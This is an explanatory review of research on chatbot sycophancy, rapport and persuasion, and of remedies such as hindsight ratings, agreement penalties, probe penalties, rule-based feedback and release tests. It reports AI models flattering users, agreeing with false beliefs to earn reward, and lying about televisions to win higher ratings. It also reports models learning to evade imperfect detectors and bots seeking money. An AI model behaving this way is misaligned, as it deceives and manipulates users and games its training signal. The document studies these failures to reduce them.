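In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. The wording was identical, and an AI system had written all of it. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 1.09 points for integrity and 0.56 for competence, and were more willing to return. Yet the label had no significant effect on how right they thought they were, on their willingness to repair the relationship, or on how strongly approval affected them. The label increased trust about as much as approval did, so if trust were the main cause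 of influence, the label should have had some effect on these outcomes too.

In the other, the researchers wrote both approving and disapproving replies in two styles, one warm and human-like and one neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to either judgement, so a friendly tone was apparently not what convinced people that they had behaved well.

Trust in an adviser's objectivity may still matter. When participants saw the adviser as more objective, its approval had a stronger effect on their judgement. Participants often described the approving chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", although the chatbots were largely repeating the user's side of the story. The researchers measured perceived objectivity rather than assigning it, so people who were already inclined to accept the reply may have been more likely to call its source objective. But it is plausible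 that an adviser that seems impartial gains more influence than one that seems fond of the user.

### Strengthening a view and changing it

Cheng's participants mostly heard that they were right, which people tend to want to believe. This kind of influence makes someone more certain of a view they already hold, or more ready to act on it. A chatbot trained to please is much less able to persuade someone of a view they doubt, because it pleases people partly by agreeing with them and would have to disagree to change their minds.

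In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) asked 1,000 UK adults for their opinions on a subject such as space exploration or taxes on the rich, then had them discuss it for three to five minutes with a version of GPT-5 that argued for or against it. People rated a chatbot that shared their opinion as warmer, more competent, more trustworthy and more persuasive, but their opinions changed more when they talked to one that disagreed with them.

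People were therefore poor judges of which chatbot was influencing them. This matters for training on ratings, because a rater asked to pick the more persuasive of two replies might pick the one that merely repeats what they already think. However, some of the difference in how far people moved may not be due to persuasion. People who give a strong answer once tend to give a slightly milder one the next time, whatever happens in between. That drift would look like persuasion after a chatbot had disagreed with them and like a lack of persuasion after it had agreed. The experiment could not measure the drift because it had no group without a persuasive chatbot. The researchers also considered whether people who already agreed had no room left to move, but only 3% were at the end of the scale.

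*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains how a chatbot can also strengthen a user's view without the user liking it. The paper treats sycophancy as a bias in how the evidence people see is selected. A sycophantic model picks examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were true, instead of examples typical of the world, even though each example it picks can be accurate.

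Suppose a user is trying to find the rule behind sets of three whole numbers and suspects that all three must be even. In fact, any three numbers are allowed. Three random numbers are all even one time in eight, so a random valid set is eight times as likely to be all even if the user's guess is right. A chatbot that picks examples only to please the user would supply 2, 4, 6 and then 8, 14, 20. If the user first thought the two rules equally likely and assumes the examples were picked at random, these two sets raise the odds to 64 to 1, or 98% confidence in the wrong rule. Two sets that really were random would have had a 98% chance of including an odd number and disproving the guess.

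The user in this example reasons correctly except in assuming that the examples are a fair sample. The experiment also used number rules, and people's confidence in their own hypothesis rose by an average of 5.4 points over three rounds with a GPT model that had no special instructions. Something similar may happen in conversations about quarrels. Cheng's team found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view, so participants had less to weigh against their own account.

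### Changing only the manner

A direct test of the argument keeps a chatbot's case the same, varies how warmly the chatbot presents it, and measures how much people change their minds. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) ran such a test with 407 people in the UK. Participants read about an invented city that needed flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the project's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which gave a fixed set of arguments that the experts had exaggerated those risks.

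Some assistants opened by praising the question and added friendly emojis. Some explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. Others did both or neither. The researchers measured persuasion as the drop in people's confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The plain assistant persuaded people most. Confidence fell about 7 points less with an assistant that was only warm, or one that only used personal analogies. An assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Participants rated the warm versions as warmer but didn't trust them more. Style also had no detectable effect on decisions. With every version, between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

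This result doesn't show that warmth generally weakens persuasion. The study had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of warmth unless it was about a third larger than the one it found. The effects of warmth and of analogies were also no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers. Emojis and "Great question" are superficial forms of warmth, and may seem out of place in a discussion of flood risk. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have made people suspect an attempt to persuade them. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a warmer manner makes the same arguments more convincing.

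Eder's experiment had a similar result. Half of its chatbots had instructions to act extroverted and half to act introverted. People found the extroverted chatbots warmer and exchanged more messages with them, but the two kinds changed opinions by almost the same amount, 0.198 and 0.200 points.

A chatbot can also influence people without being liked more. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) compared chatbots tuned to shift people's moral judgements with control chatbots. It reports that the judgements shifted, although the 53 participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference in liking.

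However, some evidence suggests that small talk may make a chatbot more persuasive. In Sasaki (2025), *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, one AI agent tried to persuade a participant and a second AI agent in the same conversation. Participants' attitudes changed most when the conversation began with an icebreaker and the second agent gave in. But this result depends on participants seeing the second agent change its mind, and ordinary chatbot users have no second agent in the conversation.

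These results agree with an earlier finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that supplying facts shifted political opinions more than relational techniques such as deep canvassing did.

### Personality and donations

People might resist a likeable chatbot's arguments about flood barriers or taxes but still do it a favour. Charitable giving is a good test of this because emotion and trust matter a lot in decisions to donate.

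In *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026), Genç, Niforatos and colleagues had 360 people talk for three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for donations to an invented wildlife charity. The chatbot had one of eight personalities, each optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to give.

The chatbot's personality changed what people thought of it. They trusted the pessimistic versions less (by 0.22 points), thought them less competent (by 0.37 points), and felt worse after talking to them. But donations did not differ significantly between the eight personalities. If anything, the pessimistic chatbots raised slightly more money, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations.

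Genç and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more gave more. Each extra point of trust was associated with giving €0.97 more, each point of perceived competence with €0.92 more, and each point of closeness to the chatbot with €1.00 more. Taken alone, these figures seem to strongly support the link between rapport and influence.

The comparison between personalities makes that hard to believe. If trust and competence changed donations at those rates, the pessimistic chatbots' lower ratings should have reduced donations by about 55 cents per person. Participants also answered the trust questions after deciding how much to give, so people who gave generously may have rated the chatbot more highly to be consistent with their donation. People who love animals may also both give more and like a chatbot that talks about animals.

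The researchers suggest that pessimistic language can exploit people by putting them in a bad mood, which makes them more compliant. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because participants who felt worse tended to give less. The study was designed to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed smaller effects of personality.

### Does human-like form persuade whatever the content?

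Lodoen and Orchard would object that these experiments measure the effect of a chatbot's messages and leave out the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. They use Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, which comes from his study of video games. It means persuasion through the rules of a system, as when a game rewards some choices and makes others impossible.

Lodoen and Orchard give the example of a person who wants to know about penguins. A search engine returns pages of sources to choose from, while a chatbot gives a finished answer in a conversational voice. They argue that each such exchange with a chatbot encourages people to accept this as the way to find things out. The fluent text also has no visible author, so it looks neutral, even though raters with tastes and biases helped shape it.

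They similarly argue that a companion chatbot that always cheers up a sad user, returns affection, and is never tired or busy may teach people to expect the same of their friends. They acknowledge that RLHF's role here is uncertain. Replika's maker said in 2023 that it intended to use the method, but they could not confirm that other companion apps used it.

Experiments can test at least one of the argument's claims, that the same content should persuade more in a human-like form. Cheng's comparison of warm and machine-like replies found no such effect on people's judgements, and Yazan's found that warmth alone had the opposite effect. But Lodoen and Orchard also cite research in which people agreed less with an AI system when it expressed uncertainty. Some features of wording evidently matter, and a confident tone may matter more than a friendly one.

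All these studies compared one chatbot reply with another, whereas the penguin example compares a reply with a list of sources. A fairer test would present the same claims, some of them false, in the form of search results, an impersonal summary and a chatbot's answer. Researchers would then record what people believed and how often they opened a source. To find out what RLHF contributes, they could have a model rewrite the same facts before and after preference training. Long-term studies, ideally beginning before people use chatbots much, would be needed to test the wider claim that years of such exchanges change what people expect of knowledge and of one another.

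### Coming back

A likeable chatbot could also gain influence because people use it more, even if no single conversation with it is more persuasive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation makes someone 2 points more certain of a view and that 10% of the accumulated effect fades before the next one. The effect levels off at 20 points, when each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last. If the person comes back half as often, about 19% fades between conversations, and the effect levels off at between 10 and 11 points. Using the chatbot twice as often therefore nearly doubles its influence, even though each conversation is no more convincing.

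There is decent evidence that people return to a chatbot that pleases them. Cheng's participants said they were more willing to consult an approving chatbot again, though this was only a stated intention. Chai's engagement experiment, which measured actual use, also supports the claim. Part of the appeal may be novelty, since the appeal faded during the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues.

It is much less clear that the effects add up. The tenth approving reply about the same quarrel may have far less effect than the first, or the user may start to discount approval that never varies. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) proposes that repeated flattery leads to overconfidence and emotional dependence, but this is a theory without data. To test influence, a trial like that of Kirk and colleagues would need to have each chatbot make the same claims in the last week, then check whether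 people who had spent the month with a warmer chatbot accepted more of them.

### Which steps hold

There is good evidence that people trust a chatbot more when it agrees with them, and that they return to one they find pleasing. The effect of a warm tone on trust is less certain. It made people feel closer to a chatbot in the month-long trial but did not raise trust in Yazan's single session. The claim that people scrutinize a chatbot less when they trust it is mostly an inference from psychological theory. None of these experiments on chatbots' manner recorded whether people checked a chatbot's claims less often when they liked it.

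Chatbots that agree with people make them more certain, but the agreement seems to do this directly, whether or not people come to like the chatbot. There is little evidence that liking a chatbot makes people more likely to adopt views they doubted. The risk for Priya is therefore greater if she already half believes that her friend has been selfish. A chatbot that takes her side could convince her in one conversation, before she grows fond of it.

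## Can the usefulness be kept without the side effects?

A developer might want a chatbot that follows instructions as well as current ones do but doesn't tell users whatever they hope to hear. They could change how people rate answers, correct the reward, base feedback on written rules, or decline to release any model that fails certain tests. Most of these remedies have drawbacks, and researchers have tried few of them on models as large as the ones people now use.

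### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

The easiest change is to tell raters to watch for sycophancy, which Lambert says developers often don't think to do. But raters can't mark down what they don't notice, and Hosking and colleagues' raters missed most of the errors in assertive answers even when looking for them. Independent raters might also help, but nobody has tested this, and such raters know less than users about what makes an answer useful.

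Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that much of the trouble comes from people rating advice as soon as they get it. Advice is useful if it leads to a good decision, but at that point people can only guess how the decision will turn out. The advice itself shapes that guess, so a chatbot can earn a higher rating by making people too optimistic.

Liang and colleagues' main example is a shop's chatbot that can see the features of three televisions when the customer can't. The customer needs 8K resolution, which none of them has. If the chatbot claims that one does, the customer may leave a good rating and go home with the wrong television. An honest answer may get a lower rating because the customer leaves with nothing. They score a purchase that fails the requirement as −1 and no purchase as 0. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid. By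 this measure the honest answer is better, even if the lie gets the higher rating.

Their remedy is hindsight simulation. A language model simulates the customer's decision and what happens next, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing the result. With U as the value of the outcome to the user, the two kinds of rating estimate different things:

- Immediate rating: the average of U, given what the evaluator believes about the televisions after reading the answer.
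- Hindsight rating: the average of U, given facts from a simulation that never sees the answer.

The chatbot's answer can change what the customer buys, whether or not the customer rates it with hindsight. But a rating given with hindsight depends on what the television turns out to be like, which the answer can't change. The simulation may contain mistakes, but the chatbot can't earn a better rating by adding to them.

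The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, with 10,000 comparisons for each kind of advice. They then had 200 people try two versions of the Llama 3 model in ten shopping scenarios.

| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
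| Value of the outcome (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two versions about equally until they found out what they had bought, so a company that collected only first reactions would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The training also had small effects outside shopping. On a sycophancy test where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the hindsight version 0.667.

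A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and made the comparisons used in training. The chatbot therefore learned from an imitation of human ratings, although real people tested the result. Shopping is also an easy case, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. To rate advice to Priya in the same way, a simulation would have to predict how her friend in Leeds would take a message and whether Priya would be glad she had sent it. Liang and colleagues accept that decisions with several stages will need more elaborate simulations.

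### A penalty for agreement

Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest correction that stops training from making agreement with false beliefs more common. For a prompt that reveals a false belief, they consider every policy that agrees with the user no more often than the base policy does. They then pick the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would produce. They prove that exactly one policy fits this description, and that developers would get it by training as usual on a corrected reward:

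r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ(x) × A(x, y)

A(x, y) is 1 if the response agrees with the false belief and 0 if it does not. The size of the penalty is

λ(x) = max{0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)}

As before, m₁ is the average weight, exp(βr), of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

If the user who asked whether they were right to send an angry email was plainly wrong, the penalty is ln(7.59)/5, or 0.405, since m₁ was 7.59 and m₀ was 1 at β = 5. This exactly cancels the reward gap, so the share of validating answers stays at 20% instead of rising to 65%.

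When rewards vary within a group, the penalty differs from the gap between the averages. In an earlier example, every agreeing answer had a reward of 1, while 99 out of 100 corrections had a reward of 0 and the remaining one had a reward of 3. The gap between the averages is 0.97, but the penalty is 0.83 at β = 1. At β = 3 the penalty is zero, because training at that pressure already makes agreement rarer.

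The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount. This changes how often the model agrees, but any two corrections keep the relative probabilities that ordinary training would have given them. In this sense the penalty preserves what is useful, so a model that raters taught to prefer a clear correction to a muddled one keeps that preference.

Even in theory, the penalty only stops agreement from rising above the base policy's level, so it would not reduce sycophancy that a model had already learned from example responses, as some open models seem to have done. Working out a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs, but this controls agreement only on average, so agreement could still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

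In practice, the difficult part is building the detector that supplies A. It has to recognise agreement, and something has to establish that the user's belief is false. An answer can support a user without agreeing outright, for instance by mentioning only the facts on their side. Any real detector will make mistakes, and training against it will tend to favour answers that benefit from them. The chatbot might then learn to agree in ways the detector misses, which is over-optimisation again with a different score.

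Shapira and colleagues proved that their correction is the smallest one but didn't train a model with it, so they haven't tested whether it keeps more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder correction would. They consider sycophancy fairly easy to reduce with a reliable detector.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a related penalty. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity as it scored them. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's output from the reward. The output is negative for answers that look independent, so subtracting it raises their reward.

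A test of the method used 300 poems, each with a user who claimed to like or dislike it. A chatbot wrote up to 32 drafts of feedback, and the reward model picked the best. GPT-4 then judged how often feedback was more positive when the user stated an opinion than when the user stated none. Choosing from more drafts widened the difference in this rate between liked and disliked poems under the ordinary reward, but narrowed it when the penalty was added.

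This reduction is real, but it was shown on one narrow task and without reinforcement learning, which would have given the chatbot more opportunity to exploit the probe's mistakes. Papadatos and Freedman warn that probes can be brittle, and they leave the trade-off with performance to later work. They also describe an earlier remedy, fine-tuning on made-up examples, which reduced sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research but brought no improvement on questions about politics or philosophy.

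### Rules instead of preferences

If people's preferences contain the bias, developers could try to train chatbots without using those preferences. Shapira and colleagues think their results support using feedback from explicit rules or from other models.

Quan Cheng, who was not part of the team that studied quarrels, takes this further in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026). Cheng argues that when a rater picks the better of two answers, that one choice combines accuracy, tone, length and much else, and it also rewards agreement with the user because agreement tends to accompany the rest. But someone can check whether an answer breaks a prohibition such as "do not fabricate citations" without weighing anything else, and each new prohibition rules out more bad answers without letting any back in. Cheng claims that with enough prohibitions, the remaining answers will be roughly acceptable.

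The paper reports no experiments. It relies partly on earlier work in which models penalised only for wrong solutions learned mathematics as well as models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. But a program can check a mathematical solution and can't check whether praise for a poem is excessive, so applying a rule like "Don't flatter" still takes the judgement that raters find difficult. A chatbot could also obey every prohibition by declining to answer. Cheng concedes that negative rules may not work for helpfulness, creativity and tone, and would leave those to preferences. That is a large concession here, because much of the rapport comes from tone.

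The best-known example Cheng gives is Constitutional AI, but that method also trains on comparisons, with a model as the judge. Cheng also claims, citing Sharma and colleagues, that Claude is less sycophantic than models trained mainly on human preferences. But Sharma's team found that two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2.

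AI raters can inherit human biases. In Liang's experiment, an AI model's immediate ratings were enough to teach a chatbot to lie about televisions. The model was imitating a customer, so its ratings had the same weakness as a customer's. Earlier work found that language models acting as judges favoured vague and sycophantic answers more than people did. Replacing the human rater with an AI therefore isn't enough. It probably matters more what the AI rater has to judge and what information it has when it does so.

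Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is the most detailed recent account of AI feedback aimed at reducing sycophancy, though the company is describing its own product. It covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't, and people pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

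Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations about relationships in which users push back the way real people do. Claude gave two answers to each, and a second copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution. To test the results, Anthropic gave new models real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, and had them continue as if the earlier replies were their own. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved on other subjects.

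Anthropic does not claim causation, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude also wrote the answers, graded them in training and graded the final test, so the test would have missed any flattery that Claude models fail to recognise. Staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

The difficult conversations in that test came from users who had clicked the feedback button. A developer can use a thumbs-down to find a bad answer without making the click part of the reward, which is safer than the use of clicks that contributed to OpenAI's trouble in April 2025.

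### Tests before release

After that episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's impression. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to the views of staff who talk with a model before release. These are sensible responses, but outsiders can't easily tell how often the company has acted on them.

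In late 2025, OpenAI also began testing for attachment, using language models to grade whether ChatGPT breaks the company's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence in a set of hard cases. By the release of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made emotional reliance part of its standard safety review. Scores on such tests don't show how common a problem is because, as OpenAI explains, the cases are close to a worst case and are typically long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. The company has started to measure live use separately.

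OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder version of this test. A simulated user tries to draw the model into unhealthy reliance over a long conversation, and graders check every reply. The company reports that GPT-6 Astra broke the rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both in this test and in tests for users under 18. Under its policy, the model should not encourage exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. For teenagers, the policy also rules out romantic role-play and the model presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships.

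Progress is less visible at Anthropic. In July 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in its evaluations of user wellbeing. It also publishes its measures against sycophancy alongside its work on conversations about suicide and self-harm.

All these results come from the companies that made the models. They chose the policies, cases and graders, so the results are more useful for comparing one company's models with each other than for comparing models from different companies. Independent evidence is older. The *Science* study, which found that 11 models sided with users far more often than people did, came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 and used different prompts, so it can't confirm or contradict the reported improvements.

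Companies can also correct test scores for style. OpenAI's main health test gives answers credit for covering items on a list, which favours long answers, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points. OpenAI doesn't report using this correction as a reward in training.

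Laws mostly don't regulate how chatbots are trained. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and, at least every three hours, remind users they know to be minors to take a break. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted reward tactics that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed that part. China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. Its internet regulator's December 2025 draft addressed training more directly. The draft barred providers from making dependence a design goal, set standards for training data, and generally required separate consent before providers trained on users' sensitive conversations. Neither the California law nor the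 Chinese draft specifies how much a reward may favour warmth or agreement.

### Less flattery, but no less persuasion

A chatbot that stops flattering people could be just as persuasive as before, or more so. Hackenburg and colleagues found that chatbots tended to be more persuasive on political issues when they made more factual claims, and penalising a chatbot for agreeing with users doesn't reduce the number of claims it makes. The penalty also doesn't change how likely one correction is relative to another, so if raters favour confident, detailed corrections, training still favours them.

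A less agreeable chatbot also has more chances to change someone's mind. In the experiment by Eder and colleagues, people's views shifted more after talking to a chatbot that disagreed with them than after talking to one that shared their view. Anthropic's grader counts willingness to push back and to hold a position under challenge as signs that Claude is not sycophantic, but these are also traits of a good debater.

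Some of this is desirable, because correcting a user's false belief is more useful if the correction convinces them. But a chatbot that has learned to stand its ground may also do so when it is wrong. A test of sycophancy would not reveal this unless it included users who were right to object. To find out how the chatbot's persuasiveness had changed, developers would have to measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

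### Teaching people how the training works

If chatbots remain persuasive, people could learn to be harder to persuade. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, built a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which people act as a language model. They guess the next token, imitate example answers, and then choose between two acceptable answers to earn a reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

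Afterwards, each of the 274 participants, all US adults, talked with one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means, and the third helped participants book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels.

The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower after the tutorial. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the chatbot whose only goal was to get money, and cutting the odds by 42% would lower that to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 1% to a 66% reduction in the odds. No real money changed hands, although the researchers asked people to act as if it would.

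The tutorial also made people less responsive to the charity and the hotel assistant. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to build a general resistance, which could weaken beneficial persuasion, such as encouragement to exercise. There were some signs that it also made people more selective. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did (an average of $71.81 against $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But these groups were small, and comparing only people who paid loses some of the benefit of random assignment.

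It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. People rated their own understanding of AI higher after it, but this did not predict whether they resisted, and their trust in AI fell no further than the control group's. The tutorial included examples of manipulation and had participants choose persuasive messages, so they may have learned to spot a sales pitch without learning much about RLHF. Playing a game is also more engaging than watching a video. The researchers tested people straight away, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

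The experiment also casts doubt on tests with simulated users. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% when GPT-4o tried to get money from another AI model, well above the 32.4% for people in the control group. Simulated users may also differ from real ones in tests of emotional reliance, and could make a chatbot look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### When users want the old chatbot back

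Changing a chatbot's manner can upset its users, as OpenAI found in August 2025 when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying users and announced that it would make GPT-5 warmer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that was still hundreds of thousands of people.

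These protests don't show whether GPT-4o was good or bad for the people who missed it. The complaints weren't necessarily symptoms of dependence, since GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides flattery, and some people had lost a tool they knew how to use. Suddenly removing a chatbot can also hurt someone who relies on it for company. The protests also give a company a business reason to restore some of the warmth, regardless of the results of its own sycophancy tests.

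A chatbot could in principle be warm without flattering its users, though Ibrahim and colleagues found that training for warmth can also bring some flattery. A colder model might avoid the errors that came with warmth in their experiment, but a frightened or grieving user may stop reading before reaching the accurate information.

A developer can also overcorrect and make a chatbot contrary. Suppose a user is right, the model agrees 80% of the time before training, and raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time. At β = 5, ordinary training raises agreement to 97%. If a faulty detector treats the user's belief as false and applies a penalty of 0.8, agreement falls to 36%, even though the user is right. Some tests, such as Papadatos and Freedman's, would miss a milder form of this fault. A chatbot that disliked every poem equally would pass their test because its feedback would not differ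 between poems the user liked and poems the user disliked.

Tests therefore need to count unnecessary disagreement as well as unnecessary praise. Anthropic gives an example of an answer that avoids both. A user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Claude Opus 4.7 replied that the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.
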